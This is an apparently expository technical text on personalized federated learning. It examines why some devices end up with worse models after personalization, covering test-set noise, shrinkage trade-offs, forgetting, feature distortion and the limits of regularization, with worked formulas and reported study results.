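The average gain was almost the same in the two Stack Overflow studies, 1.2 pp in one and 1.3 pp in the other, but 25.6% of devices lost accuracy in the first and 14% in the second. Pillutla and colleagues personalized one block of a transformer, on devices that could take part in training. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the whole of an older type of network, on devices that were new to it. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap, and so could the length of the test.

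### Losses against the local-only model

More recent counts by Mueller and Street use the local-only model as the baseline, so they measure negative transfer and aren't directly comparable with the figures above. Mueller and Street compared their own method, FedDES, with six others in eight settings. Three settings divide the CIFAR-10 photos among 20 simulated devices, with increasingly different mixes of classes. A fourth divides drawings and photos in different styles among 12 devices. The other four use brain scans from 8 institutions, intensive-care records from 50 hospitals, cell data from 4 laboratory studies and simulated payments from 5 banks. Mueller and Street counted a device as worse off only if it scored more than 0.5 points below its local-only model, and averaged the share of such devices over three runs.

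| Method | What the devices share | Lowest share worse off | Highest share worse off | Settings where most were worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedGH | a final prediction layer | 16.7% | 72.2% | 3 of 8 |
| FML | a small auxiliary model | 8.3% | 60.0% | 1 of 8 |
| FedTGP | a typical representation of each class | 13.3% | 80.0% | 3 of 8 |
| pFedMoE | a feature extractor | 46.7% | 70.8% | 5 of 8 |
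| dFLMoE | everyone's final layers | 23.3% | 60.0% | 1 of 8 |
| Equal vote | everyone's local-only models | 13.9% | 98.3% | 5 of 8 |
| FedDES | everyone's local-only models, chosen for each example | 0% | 15.3% | none |

The equal vote did worst where the devices had very different classes. Most of the models voting on a photo had been trained on few or no photos of its class, and they outvoted the few models trained on more.

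Methods that improved the average again left some devices worse off. On the intensive-care records, FedGH raised the average score from 66.2 to 66.7 points, but half of the hospitals would have done better training alone. FML was the most consistent of the five published competitors, with a better average than local-only training in seven of the eight settings. In those seven, it still left 8% to 32% of devices worse off.

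The losses vary widely in size. Mueller and Street also report the total loss divided by the total number of devices, and dividing that figure by the share of devices worse off gives roughly the average loss per affected device. This is about 1 point for FML on the drawings and photos, and about 11 points for FedTGP on the intensive-care records, where two thirds of hospitals were worse off.

The 0.5-point margin is meant to allow for noise in individual scores, but it is too narrow for some of these datasets. The average hospital has about 1,040 intensive-care stays, with 156 used for testing. If 12% of those test patients died, that makes 19 deaths. The score is balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on patients who died and the accuracy on those who survived, so misclassifying one more death lowers it by 2.6 points. A single patient could therefore move many hospitals across the margin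 in either direction.

In *FedIncome* (2026), however, most participants did better with a shared federated model, without personalization, than with models trained only on their own data. The models estimated borrowers' incomes for a digital-lending consortium. In tests on later data, R² (the share of the variation in income that the model explains) rose by an average of 0.152 for participants with little data, 0.068 for those with a moderate amount and 0.027 for those with the most. This fits the usual expectation that participants with the least data have the most to gain from joining.

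### What newer studies report

No later study seems to have repeated, on a similar scale, the 2022 counts of devices that lost accuracy compared with the shared model. Newer papers tend to report other measures. In *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025), each device fine-tunes the shared model for 15 passes through its data. The paper uses five metrics, including the spread of accuracies and the accuracy of the worst device, but none of them counts the devices that lost accuracy.

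*Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* (2026) does compare models immediately before and after personalization. On a set of photos in 100 classes, two existing methods raised average accuracy on the devices' own data by 7 to 13 percentage points but lowered accuracy across all classes by about the same amount. This loss matters, but a device can get worse at classes that are rare in its data and still become more accurate on its own test examples, in which case it doesn't count as hurt.

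Today's language models are far larger than those in the 2022 next-word experiments, which had four to six million parameters. Research on personalizing these larger models through federated learning has mostly used small groups of devices. *FLAME* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for fine-tuning language models on 12 devices with multiple-choice questions and on 8 devices with text-generation tasks. It reports better accuracy than every competing method, and better calibration (a closer match between how confident the model is and how often it is right). With 12 devices, each one makes up more than 8% of the total, so even a perfect count of hurt devices would give only a rough idea of how common losses are. The loss rates from 2022 may or may not apply to these larger models.

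### The same device can gain in one run and lose in the next

Pillutla and colleagues repeated their experiments with five random seeds. A seed determines the random choices in training, such as which devices take part in each round. On Stack Overflow, the average accuracy with a personal output layer had a standard deviation of only 0.01 percentage points between runs. But some devices gained accuracy from personalization in one run and lost it in another. Whether personalization hurts these devices depends on which of several equally legitimate models training produces.

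The test adds a separate source of chance. Jiang and Vidyashankar (2026), in *Federated Nonparametric Regression with Heterogeneous Clients*, split the error in a device's measured gain into two parts:

measured gain − expected gain = (gain of the trained models − expected gain) + (measured gain − gain of the trained models)

The expected gain is the average gain over many training runs. The first bracket is luck in training, because another run would have produced different models. The second is luck in testing, because the same models would have scored differently on another set of test examples. Jiang and Vidyashankar use a simple regression method, measure gain as the reduction in squared error and take the local-only model as the baseline, but the equation holds for any measure and either baseline.

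Researchers need the expected gain to tell whether a method is bad for certain users, but choosing between two models a phone has already received requires the gain of those particular models.

Repeating an experiment with new seeds but the same test examples shows only how much the results vary because of chance in training. If a device's 200 test words happen to suit the shared model, the device will appear to lose accuracy in run after run, and five such runs will look like solid evidence of a real loss. Mueller and Street avoided this problem by letting the seed also change how the data was split into training and test sets.

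Averaging the count of devices that lost accuracy over several runs doesn't remove either kind of luck. Wu and colleagues found that 14% of Stack Overflow devices lost accuracy, give or take 2.4 percentage points between runs. The figure is repeatable, but if chance alone made 14% of devices look hurt, it would do so in every run, possibly to different devices each time. Checking this would require averaging each device's accuracy change over the runs before counting the losses.

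Jiang and Vidyashankar also point out that the devices' gains aren't independent, because all the devices use the same federated model. An unlucky training run can lower accuracy on many devices at once, so the number of devices that lose accuracy can vary more between runs than it would if their gains were independent.

### How a short test makes gains look like losses

To check the effect of chance in testing, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same Stack Overflow devices and changed only the number of test examples. With fewer examples, the measured accuracy changes covered a wider range. Since the models were the same, the extra spread came entirely from measurement error.

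The size of this error is easy to work out. Give each test example a score of +1 if it is newly right, −1 if it is newly wrong and 0 if both models do equally well on it. The measured accuracy change is the average of these scores. With R as the true share of newly right examples, W as the true share of newly wrong ones and m independent test examples, its standard error is

√[ (R + W − (R − W)²) / m ]

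Suppose that personalization makes 6% of a device's predictions newly right and 4.5% newly wrong. The true gain is 1.5 pp, about what the Stack Overflow experiments found on average. With 400 test examples the standard error is

√[ (0.06 + 0.045 − 0.015²) / 400 ] ≈ 0.0162

or 1.6 pp, which is larger than the gain itself. If every device in a federation had exactly this true gain, so that personalization hurt nobody, the share that looked hurt would depend on the length of the test as follows.

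| Test examples per device | Standard error | Devices that look hurt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 pp | 32% |
| 400 | 1.6 pp | 18% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 pp | 7% |
| 5,000 | 0.5 pp | 0.05% |

These figures use the normal approximation, which counts half of any ties as losses. With 400 examples per device, about 16% of devices would score strictly lower and another 4% would tie. Each device needs roughly 2,500 examples to bring the share of devices counted as losses below 1%.

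These results assume that each device tests both models on the same examples. If each device tested them on two separate sets of 400 examples, with accuracies of 25% and 26.5%, about 31% of devices would appear to lose accuracy instead of 18%.

The formula treats test examples as independent, so it understates the noise when they are correlated. Words in the same sentence share a topic and a style, so a model that improves on one of them is more likely to improve on the next. Suppose the 400 test words come from sentences of 20 words each, and the scores of any two words in a sentence have a correlation of 0.05. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The 400 words give only as much information as about 205 independent ones, and the share of devices that appear to lose accuracy rises from 18% to 25%.

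Medical images can be a more extreme case, because many test images may come from only a few patients. Mueller and Street divided brain scans into slices and classified each slice by whether it showed a tumour. They included institutions with at least 25 patients and used 15% of each institution's data for testing, keeping all of a patient's slices on the same side of the split. The smallest institution has about 1,900 slices, so its test set has close to 300. An institution with 25 patients would be testing on only about four people.

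### What chance could explain in the published counts

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the 2022 results chance alone could produce. This again assumes that personalization changes about 10.5% of predictions from right to wrong or back, and that every device has the same true gain as the average. Chance would then make 25.6% of devices lose accuracy, as Pillutla and colleagues found, if each device were tested on about 300 words, and 14%, as in Motley, if each were tested on about 720.

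Both lengths are plausible. Pillutla and colleagues accepted users with as few as ten test posts and cut each post off after 20 words, so the smallest tests had at most 200 words. In Motley, the average user has about 200 test sentences, but a few prolific users raise that average, and a typical user has far fewer. Chance could therefore explain much of both counts. A difference in test length could also explain why one count is nearly twice the other, even if the real harm is the same.

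TedMulti fits the same pattern. With a true gain of 0.2 percentage points and 1,000 test words per device, chance alone would make 42% of devices appear to lose accuracy. Wu and colleagues measured a loss on 40%.

Chance is a less likely explanation for the losses on the landmark photos. A device in Motley has 65 test photos on average, and fine-tuning raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. Even if 10% of its photos went from right to wrong, a device of average size with that true gain would have only about a 0.3% chance of a measured loss. Wu and colleagues found losses on 5.6% of devices. Those devices either had far fewer photos than average or truly gained much less than the others. The text datasets therefore have the largest shares of devices that lost accuracy but provide the weakest evidence of real harm, and the small share on Landmarks is probably stronger evidence.

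All this assumes that every device has the same true gain, which is surely false. People differ in how far their data depart from everyone else's, and in how much data they have to train on. Wu and colleagues also cut the data available for *personalizing* to a half and then a quarter of the original amount. Average accuracy after fine-tuning dropped quickly. Noisy test scores can't explain a drop in the average over many devices, so small training samples really do produce worse personalized models. (That experiment shows smaller gains on average, though, and not how many devices fell below the shared model.)

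A researcher who has each device's result can estimate how much of the variation is real, because the two kinds of variation add up:

(spread of measured changes)² = (spread of true changes)² + (typical standard error)²

Suppose the measured changes in accuracy average 1.5 percentage points (pp) with a standard deviation of 2 pp, and the typical standard error is 1.6 pp, as with 400 test examples. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 23% of devices have a measured loss. Removing the error's contribution to the spread leaves a true standard deviation of about 1.2 pp, so only about 10% of devices would truly lose accuracy. On net, noise would account for more than half of the measured losses.

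Chance also gives some hurt devices a measured gain. When the average gain is positive, more devices have a true change just above zero than just below it, so chance makes more small gains look like losses than the reverse, and the count of hurt devices is too high. If personalization made the average device worse, the count would be too low. The subtraction corrects the total in both cases, but it doesn't show which devices are worse off. For a device whose measured change is close to zero, only more test examples can show that.

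## Why adapting to a device's own data can make its model worse

A personalized model learns from one device's examples, and a small sample may not represent that device's data well. This alone can make some devices worse off. The effect is easiest to see when each device estimates a single number instead of training a neural network.

### Estimating one number

Suppose a keyboard app has to estimate the average length of its owner's messages. The average across all owners, the shared value, is 10 words. One owner's true average differs from the shared value by an unknown d words. The owner's phone stores n messages, and their average (the local average) differs from the owner's true average by a random error e with variance s. If the lengths of an owner's messages have a variance of 20, a standard deviation of about 4.5 words, then s = 20/n, which is 1 with 20 messages and 0.1 with 200.

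To personalize, the phone moves a fraction w of the way from the shared value to the local average:

estimate = shared value + w · (local average − shared value)

Here w is a number between 0 and 1, not a model's parameters as in earlier formulas. At w = 0 the phone keeps the shared value, and at w = 1 it relies only on its own messages, like a device with a local-only model.

The local average lies d + e above the shared value, so the estimate misses the owner's true average by

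w · (d + e) − d = w · e − (1 − w) · d

The phone has taken on a fraction w of the sampling error, and a fraction 1 − w of the real difference remains. Since e is zero on average, squaring this and averaging over all the messages the owner might have written gives

expected squared error = (1 − w)²d² + w²s

The shared value misses by d, so its squared error is d². Personalization therefore hurts the phone in expectation if

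(1 − w)²d² + w²s > d²

Subtracting (1 − w)²d² from both sides leaves w²s > w(2 − w)d², which is the same as

d² < ws / (2 − w)

Adapting increases a phone's expected error if its owner is close enough to the average, because moving away from the shared value then has little benefit and adds sampling error. The table below gives the expected squared errors for phones with 20 messages that move halfway (s = 1, w = 0.5).

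| Owner's true average | Shared value | Personalized estimate | Local average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words (d = 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10.5 words (d = 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 11 words (d = 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 12 words (d = 2) | 4 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 13 words (d = 3) | 9 | 2.5 | 1 |

Personalizing makes the model worse for the phones in the top two rows. The break-even point is at d² = 1/3, or about 0.58 words from the shared value.

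### Why so many devices can lose while the average improves

Suppose that d follows a bell curve across owners, with variance 1. Personalization then halves the average squared error, from 1 with the shared value to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. But it raises the expected error for every owner within 0.58 words of the shared value, about 44% of them. These increases are small, averaging 0.17 and never exceeding 0.25, while the expected error for the other 56% falls by 1.02 on average.

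If v is the variance of d across owners, the average error is (1 − w)²v + w²s, which is lowest at w = v/(v + s). When v = s = 1, this gives w = 1/2, so the setting that makes the model worse for 44% of devices also gives the lowest average error.

That figure averages over all the messages each owner might have written. With one particular set of 20 messages per phone, results vary by chance, and about 35% of phones end up with an estimate further from the truth than the shared value was. It is impossible to tell in advance which phones these will be. If a phone's messages average one word longer than the shared value, moving halfway has a 36% chance of making its estimate worse. If they average three words longer, the chance is still 14%. In both cases, moving halfway is still the best choice given the information available on the phone.

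More data reduce the losses. With w still at one half, the results depend on the number of messages as follows.

| Messages per phone | s | Average error (shared value: 1) | Phones hurt in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1.25 | 75% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 44% |
| 80 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 14% |

With five messages, even the average error increases. Lowering w to 0.2 would reduce the average error to 0.8, but the model would still get worse for about half of the phones.

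These percentages aren't forecasts for real keyboards, because accuracy behaves differently from squared error. A slightly worse model often still gives the same answer. But the example matches two findings from real datasets. Pillutla and colleagues found that most of the losses occurred on devices with few examples. Wu and colleagues varied how much weight the nearest-neighbour method gives to a device's own examples, and found that a moderately large weight usually gave the best average accuracy, but a small one hurt the fewest devices.

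Wu and colleagues say that one cause of some devices ending up worse off is the use of the same settings for every device. They chose the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the layers to fine-tune for all devices together, so the choices suited most devices but harmed some. When they let each device choose its own settings on Stack Overflow, the results were worse than with common settings. A likely reason is that a device with few examples has too little data to choose well.

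### When to train together and when to train alone

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, studied the same trade-off for participants, such as hospitals, that can either work alone or pool their estimates. They calculated each participant's expected error exactly, including the error in the shared value, which the keyboard example ignores. If all participants have n examples each and use the pooled estimate as it stands, the best choice depends on whether n is above or below

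(variance of examples within a participant) / (variance of true values between participants)

Everyone does better together below this number and alone above it. The threshold is 20/1 = 20 messages for the keyboard and 10 examples in Donahue and Kleinberg's scenario. There, three participants with 5 examples each have an expected squared error of 2 alone and 1.3 together. With 25 examples each, the errors are 0.4 alone and 0.8 together.

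Participants with different amounts of data can have conflicting interests. Suppose two participants have 5 examples each and a third has 25. The small participants each have an error of 1.5 if they pool only with each other, and 1.55 if they include the large one. The large participant has an error of 0.40 alone and 0.41 with both of them. Because it supplies 25 of the 35 examples, the pooled estimate mostly reflects its data, including any peculiarities that the small participants don't share.

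This may help explain why many of the largest gains in Pillutla and colleagues' results were also on devices with little data. Federated averaging usually favours devices with more data, so devices with little data may be further from the shared model, and a device with a large d has a lot to gain.

Donahue and Kleinberg also analysed participants that blend the pooled estimate with their own, as the phone does. With the best w, blending always has a lower expected error than working alone. For a large federation, their formula for this error reduces to the average for the keyboard, (1 − w)²v + w²s. The expected error is an average over possible values of d, because they assume that a participant knows how much data it has but not how unusual it is. They point out that a participant far from the mean might have a much higher error than expected. The result also compares blending only with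 working alone, so it doesn't rule out that a typical participant would do better with the pooled estimate unchanged.

In *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) proved a similar result for a broader class of models that includes logistic regression. They considered m devices with N examples in total, divided fairly evenly, and measured heterogeneity by R², the average squared distance of the devices' best parameters from their mean. The error is then at most of order 1/N + R² for federated averaging and m/N for local-only training. Up to constant factors, no method has a better worst-case guarantee than federated averaging when R² is below about m/N, or than local-only training when R² is above it.

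Personalization can still reduce the average error by a constant factor, which the theorem ignores. In the keyboard example, the best w gives an average error of vs/(v + s), which is never less than half the smaller of v and s, so blending can at most halve the average error. Chen and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that the two simple methods are enough in practice.

A device's excess error is its error beyond that of its best possible model. A low average excess error across all devices guarantees little about the excess error of any one device. With 1,000 devices of equal size, one device's excess error could be up to 1,000 times the average.

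More recent work covers the settings in between. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees*, analysed models that a proximal penalty pulls toward a shared one. They proved that, with the right strength of penalty, the worst-case error on every device is of the order

1/N + min(R², 1/n)

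where n is the number of examples per device and R is now the largest distance of any device from the mean. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. It is still a guarantee for the worst case, though. A device much closer to the mean than R might do far better with the shared model than the guarantee suggests, and might lose by moving away from it.

Yu and colleagues also tested devices with fairly similar data, where the theory predicts that staying close to the shared model works better. On CIFAR-10 photos, the shared model reached 80.4% accuracy. Personalized models reached 73.0% with a low degree of personalization, 67.1% with a medium degree and 61.0% with a high one, so even the average device lost accuracy. But on handwritten characters, a low degree of personalization was slightly better than none (66.7% against 66.1%).

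### James-Stein estimation and the devices at the other extreme

Statisticians have known since the 1960s that a method can reduce the total error of a set of estimates while making some of them worse. The James-Stein rule estimates three or more unknown numbers from one noisy measurement of each by moving all the measurements part of the way toward a guess made beforehand. Whatever the true numbers are, the total expected squared error is lower than that of the measurements themselves.

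Efron and Morris (1975) give an upper limit for the total error when there are k numbers and each measurement has variance 1:

k − (k − 2)² / (k − 2 + D)

Here D is the sum of the squared differences between the true numbers and the guesses. For 100 numbers, the raw measurements have a total error of 100. If every guess is exactly right, the rule reduces this to 2. If every guess is off by 1, the total is at most 51.5, close to the halving in the keyboard example.

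The rule is sure to reduce only the total error. *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, a 2012 paper on estimates for groups such as hospitals, explains that some estimates may get worse, but improvements in the others more than make up for it. The estimates that get worse are those of unusual numbers. According to *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022), the rule does much worse than the raw measurement for values far from most of the others.

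In the keyboard example it was the typical owners who lost. The difference lies in the baseline. The James-Stein rule starts from each number's own measurement and moves toward a common value, so its losers suffer the equivalent of negative transfer. A phone has negative transfer if its personalized estimate has a larger expected error than its local average, which has an error of s:

(1 − w)²d² + w²s > s, or d² > s(1 + w)/(1 − w)

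With s = 1 and w = 0.5, this means owners more than 1.73 words from the shared value, or about 8% of all owners. So 44% of phones would do better with the shared value than with the blend, 8% would do better with their own average, and the remaining 48% do best with the blend.

A classic remedy, the limited translation estimator, caps how far each estimate can move from its own measurement. This protects devices with unusual measurements, but it doesn't help a typical phone, whose estimate may move too far from the shared value.

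### Forgetting what the device's data leave out

Training a neural network on a small sample can also make it worse at tasks the sample doesn't cover, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A typical image classifier gives each class a score. Each training step raises the score of the correct class for the current example and lowers the scores of the others. If a class never appears in the device's data, training only lowers its score, and the personalized model may stop recognizing it.

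Missing classes matter if they turn up later. In the landmark task of Pillutla and colleagues, the photos show 2,028 landmarks, but an average device has only 25 of them in its training data. Its test data contain another 10 that it hasn't trained on, as one would expect from people who travel. Photos of landmarks new to their device make up nearly 23% of all test photos.

Whether forgetting makes a device worse off overall depends on the balance between familiar and missing classes. Let q be the share of test examples from missing classes, g the gain in accuracy on familiar classes and f the loss on missing ones. Then

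accuracy change = (1 − q) · g − q · f

Suppose the shared model gets half of each kind right and the personalized model gets none of the missing classes right, so f is 50 pp. To break even, the device needs a gain on familiar landmarks of about 15 pp if q = 23% and about 33 pp if q = 40%. The same training can therefore greatly help a photographer who keeps returning to the same places and hurt one who keeps finding new ones.

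Pillutla and colleagues suggest that forgetting partly explains why personal adapters did so well on this task. Adapters, which leave most of the network shared, reached an average accuracy of 66.4%, compared with 62.9% for the best method that personalized the whole model.

Most of that difference came from extra joint training rather than from protecting the shared layers. In the 66.4% version, the devices also continued to train those layers together. When Pillutla and colleagues kept the shared layers fixed and trained only the adapters, accuracy was 63.9%, just 1 pp above full personalization. Personalizing fewer parameters is also not enough by itself, since training only the output layer, with the rest fixed, gave 53.2%.

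### Distorted features

The earlier layers of a network turn an input into a list of numbers, its features, and the output layer turns the features into an answer. Good features depend on varied data, which the federation has and a single device lacks. Fine-tuning changes them to suit one device. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* introduces the term "federated feature distortion" for this and measures it on each device as

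distortion = (1/n) Σⱼ ‖ f(shared model, xⱼ) − f(personalized model, xⱼ) ‖

where x₁, ..., xₙ are the device's examples, f gives the features that a model computes for an example, and ‖ · ‖ is the distance between the two lists. The study then averages the result over devices.

A simplified network with two linear layers shows how the distortion arises. Suppose that the shared features are already perfect for every device, and that each device needs one feature of its own which the shared output layer ignores. The shared model then makes errors on the device's data. The right correction is to give the device's own feature some weight in the output layer. But fine-tuning adjusts all the layers at once, so it also tries to correct the errors by changing the features. After one training step, each feature j becomes

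new feature j = old feature j + ηλvⱼ · (the device's own feature)

where η is the size of the training step, λ is the weight that the device's own feature should have, and vⱼ is the weight of feature j in the shared output layer. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.5 and vⱼ = 2, a tenth of the device's own feature leaks into feature j. The leak is larger when the device differs more from the others, and it affects most strongly the features that the shared model relies on most.

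The paper's remedy is to train the output layer first, with the features fixed, and then fine-tune the whole network. In the simplified case, the first stage finds the right weight for the device's own feature and removes the error completely. The second stage then has nothing to correct, so the features don't change. The researchers proved that, in this setting, two-stage training gives an average loss across all devices' data no higher than plain fine-tuning does. When the devices' inputs also differ, the researchers proved this only for λ up to some threshold.

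They also compared the two procedures on real networks. The table gives average accuracy on each device's own test data and on the test data of all the other devices.

| Dataset | Own data, plain fine-tuning | Own data, output layer first | Other devices, plain fine-tuning | Other devices, output layer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet (pictures in different styles) | 64.9% | 68.5% | 42.5% | 57.5% |
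| Digit5 (digits from different sources) | 91.2% | 91.2% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR10-C (corrupted photos, 10 classes) | 54.5% | 63.6% | 44.2% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR100-C (corrupted photos, 100 classes) | 20.1% | 32.6% | 14.5% | 25.4% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 76.2% | 77.6% | 76.3% | 77.5% |
| CelebA (faces) | 90.6% | 93.2% | 73.8% | 83.3% |

On DomainNet, models with more distorted features also lost more accuracy on other devices' data. One possible explanation was that plain fine-tuning fits the device's data more closely, so the researchers held the training loss on Digit5 near each of three fixed levels, reversing the training steps whenever it fell too low. The two-stage procedure still did better than plain fine-tuning on other devices' data at all three levels. This supports distortion as a cause because it rules out a difference in training loss as the explanation.

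The evidence that distortion hurts a device on its own data is weaker. The two-stage procedure did clearly better on own data in most rows of the table, but on Digit5 the two procedures were equal. In a further test on Digit5, the researchers swapped some labels differently on each device, so the same digit could have different labels on different devices. With 30% of labels swapped, the two-stage procedure was 17.6 pp better on other devices' data but 1.9 pp worse on the device's own. Evidently, features that are less useful in general can still work well for one device, as long as its data stay the same.

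The paper also reports "Worst", which it defines as the lowest test accuracy among all devices. This can't be the lowest accuracy on a device's own data, because for plain fine-tuning on the chest X-rays it is 76.31%, which is higher than the average on own data, 76.18%. The improvement in "Worst" on DomainNet, from 22.3% to 34.5%, therefore doesn't establish that the worst-off device became more accurate on its own data.

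Training the output layer first also does little to reduce forgetting. In a test that divided CIFAR-10 among 20 devices with very different mixes of classes, plain fine-tuning reached 87.2% accuracy on a device's own data but only 16.7% on other devices' data, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The two-stage procedure raised these figures only to 90.2% and 17.7%. An output layer trained on a few classes learns to favour them, even when the features are good.

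### When the owner's data change

More data makes personalization safer only if the owner's habits stay the same. Suppose a phone's owner writes messages that average 14 words, and the phone has stored so many of them that sampling error is negligible. The phone sets its personalized estimate to 12, halfway between the shared value of 10 and the owner's average. The owner then changes jobs, and their messages now average 10.5 words. The shared value would be off by 0.5 words, but the personalized estimate is off by 1.5.

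In general, if the old difference from the shared value was d and the new one is d′, with d positive and no sampling error, the phone is worse off whenever

d′ < wd/2

Here, that means a new average below 11 words. The phones that moved furthest from the shared value are most at risk, and they had the most to gain before the change.

To test how well fine-tuned models handle unfamiliar data, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on each device for 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 passes through its data. They tested each version on the device's own held-back examples and on examples drawn at random from all the test devices. More passes raised accuracy on the device's own examples but lowered it on the examples from all the test devices.

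The outside data usually differ more from a device's old data than its future data will, since people rarely change so much that they write like a random stranger. A mix of examples like the old ones and outside examples would be more realistic. If extra training gains 2 pp on examples like the old ones and loses 6 pp on outside ones, the device is worse off once outside examples make up more than a quarter of its new data. The best amount of fine-tuning therefore depends on how quickly the owner's habits change, which may not be clear from the stored examples.

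A personalization method can hold up well on outside data and still hurt more devices than another method does. In this test, the nearest-neighbour method offered at least as good a trade-off between accuracy on a device's own data and accuracy on outside data as the other personalization methods, even though it had hurt more devices than fine-tuning did on two of the four datasets.

Most of Motley's loss rates for phone-like datasets don't account for changes in the data over time, because Wu and colleagues could split only Stack Overflow by date. They also note that these changes create maintenance work, because someone has to decide when each device should personalize its model again.

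## Why weight decay and dropout do not remove the losses

The losses look like ordinary overfitting, since training accuracy rises even on the devices whose test accuracy falls. Weight decay and dropout, the standard treatments for overfitting, both make it harder for a network to learn accidental patterns in a small dataset. Pillutla and colleagues tried both on Stack Overflow. Weight decay made almost no difference unless it was strong enough to lower average accuracy. Dropout cut the number of devices that lost accuracy by about a quarter, which still left 193 out of 1,000.

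### Pulling toward zero or toward the shared model

Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared size of the parameters to a device's loss. With personal parameters vᵢ, the device minimizes

Fᵢ(vᵢ) + (μ/2) · ‖vᵢ‖²

where μ is the strength of the decay. The proximal penalty in Ditto has ‖vᵢ − w*‖² in the same place, so it pulls the parameters toward the shared model w* instead of toward zero.

Weight decay pulls parameters toward zero, whereas a proximal penalty pulls them toward their shared values, and this difference matters a lot when a device fine-tunes the whole network. Very strong weight decay ruins the model, because a network whose parameters are all zero gives the same answer to every input, while a very strong proximal penalty restores the shared model. Take a single parameter with a shared value of 3, on a device whose loss is ½(v − 3.4)², which is lowest at 3.4. At a strength of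 1, the proximal penalty moves the best value to 3.2, halfway back to the shared value. Weight decay of the same strength moves it to 1.7, much further from the shared value than the device's data alone would take it.

Weight decay on an adapter is close to a proximal penalty, because an adapter whose parameters are all zero leaves the model unchanged. If an adapter parameter fits the device's data best at 0.4, both penalties move it to 0.2.

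The experiment differs slightly from this in two ways. Pillutla and colleagues started the adapters on every device from the same random values rather than from zero. The devices also kept training the shared layers with the adapters in place, so setting an adapter to zero wouldn't exactly restore the original shared model.

Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, so the network can't rely on any particular combination of them. More dropout makes training noisier, but dropout has no target for the weights, so it doesn't lead the personalized model back to the shared one.

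### What the two sweeps found

Pillutla and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay on personal adapters and the dropout rate on a personal output layer. They called a setting "best" if it gave the highest average test accuracy across devices.

The best weight decay setting left the distribution of accuracy changes almost the same as with no weight decay. Stronger decay narrowed the spread between devices, which is an improvement by the usual measure of fairness, but it lowered the average and median gains, and some devices still lost accuracy.

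The best dropout rate was 0.3, meaning each unit had a 30% chance of being off at any training step. It raised average accuracy by 0.18 percentage points and reduced the number of hurt devices by about a quarter, from 256 to 193. Higher rates made the results for individual devices worse. The claim in the paper's introduction that weight decay and dropout "do not mitigate this issue" is too strong for dropout, which was partly successful.

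Some of that success comes from the higher average alone. Without dropout, the average gain was about 1.2 pp. If the accuracy changes follow a bell curve with 25.6% of devices below zero, their standard deviation is about 1.9 pp. Moving the whole curve up by 0.18 pp leaves roughly 225 devices below zero. Reaching 193 also requires a narrower curve, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 pp.

Dropout may have narrowed the curve by protecting some devices from real harm, or it may only have reduced measurement error. The measurement error in a device's accuracy change grows with the share of predictions that personalization changes, whether for better or worse. If the whole spread was measurement error, dropout could have narrowed the curve this much just by making the personalized models change about a quarter fewer predictions. We can't tell from the counts which explanation is right.

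They are also net figures. The 193 devices may not all be among the original 256, because some devices gain in one training run and lose in another.

### Smaller steps in the wrong direction

The keyboard example from the previous section helps to explain why stronger regularization works so poorly. There, each phone moves a fraction w of the way from the shared value to the average of its own messages. If its loss is half the squared distance from that local average, a proximal penalty of strength λ has exactly this effect, with

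w = 1 / (1 + λ)

A stronger penalty therefore means a smaller w. The table shows results for phones with 20 messages each, where sampling error and real differences between owners each have variance 1.

| Penalty λ | w | Average error (shared value: 1) | Phones hurt in expectation | Phones worse off with one particular set of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 44% | 35% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 18% | 27% |
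| 99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 6% | 25% |

At λ = 9, personalization has lost almost two thirds of its average benefit, but 18% of phones still have a higher expected error than with the shared value. At λ = 99, it has lost 96% of the benefit, and 6% of phones are still worse off. Some phones remain worse off in expectation as long as there is any personalization. When w is small, the benefit shrinks in proportion to w, but the share of phones made worse off shrinks only in proportion to the square root of w, so dividing w by 100 divides the benefit by about 100 and the share by about 10.

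The last column gives the share of phones whose estimate ends up further from the truth, given the messages they happen to have stored. However strong the penalty, this share stays above 25% until w is exactly zero. Even a tiny step makes the estimate worse if it goes in the wrong direction, and a penalty shortens the step without changing its direction. For example, an owner's messages may really be a little shorter than average, while the 20 on the phone happen to be longer. The estimate then moves up when it should move down. Mistakes of this kind happen on a quarter of the phones.

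A much better argument for regularization is that it makes the losses smaller. The largest expected loss for any phone is w²s, where s is the variance of the sampling error. It falls from 0.25 at λ = 1 to 0.01 at λ = 9, while over a third of the average benefit remains. Anyone who minds large losses more than frequent ones could reasonably choose the stronger penalty. Tiny changes to a neural network also tend to leave its predictions unchanged, so many of these small losses would appear as ties in an accuracy test.

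However, a researcher who tunes for the average would not choose λ = 9, because the average error is lowest at λ = 1. The same may have happened in the weight-decay sweep. A strength chosen for its average accuracy does not necessarily prevent losses that larger gains outweigh.

The other difficulty is that one strength has to serve every owner. If a phone knew its owner's true difference from the shared value, d, it could set

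w = d² / (d² + s)

and no phone would be hurt in expectation. Phones with typical owners would barely move, and phones with unusual owners would move a long way. But a phone can learn about d only from its stored messages, and with 20 messages the sampling error is as large as the typical difference it is trying to detect. A common penalty makes no attempt to separate the two. It shrinks a justified adjustment by the same proportion as an accidental one.

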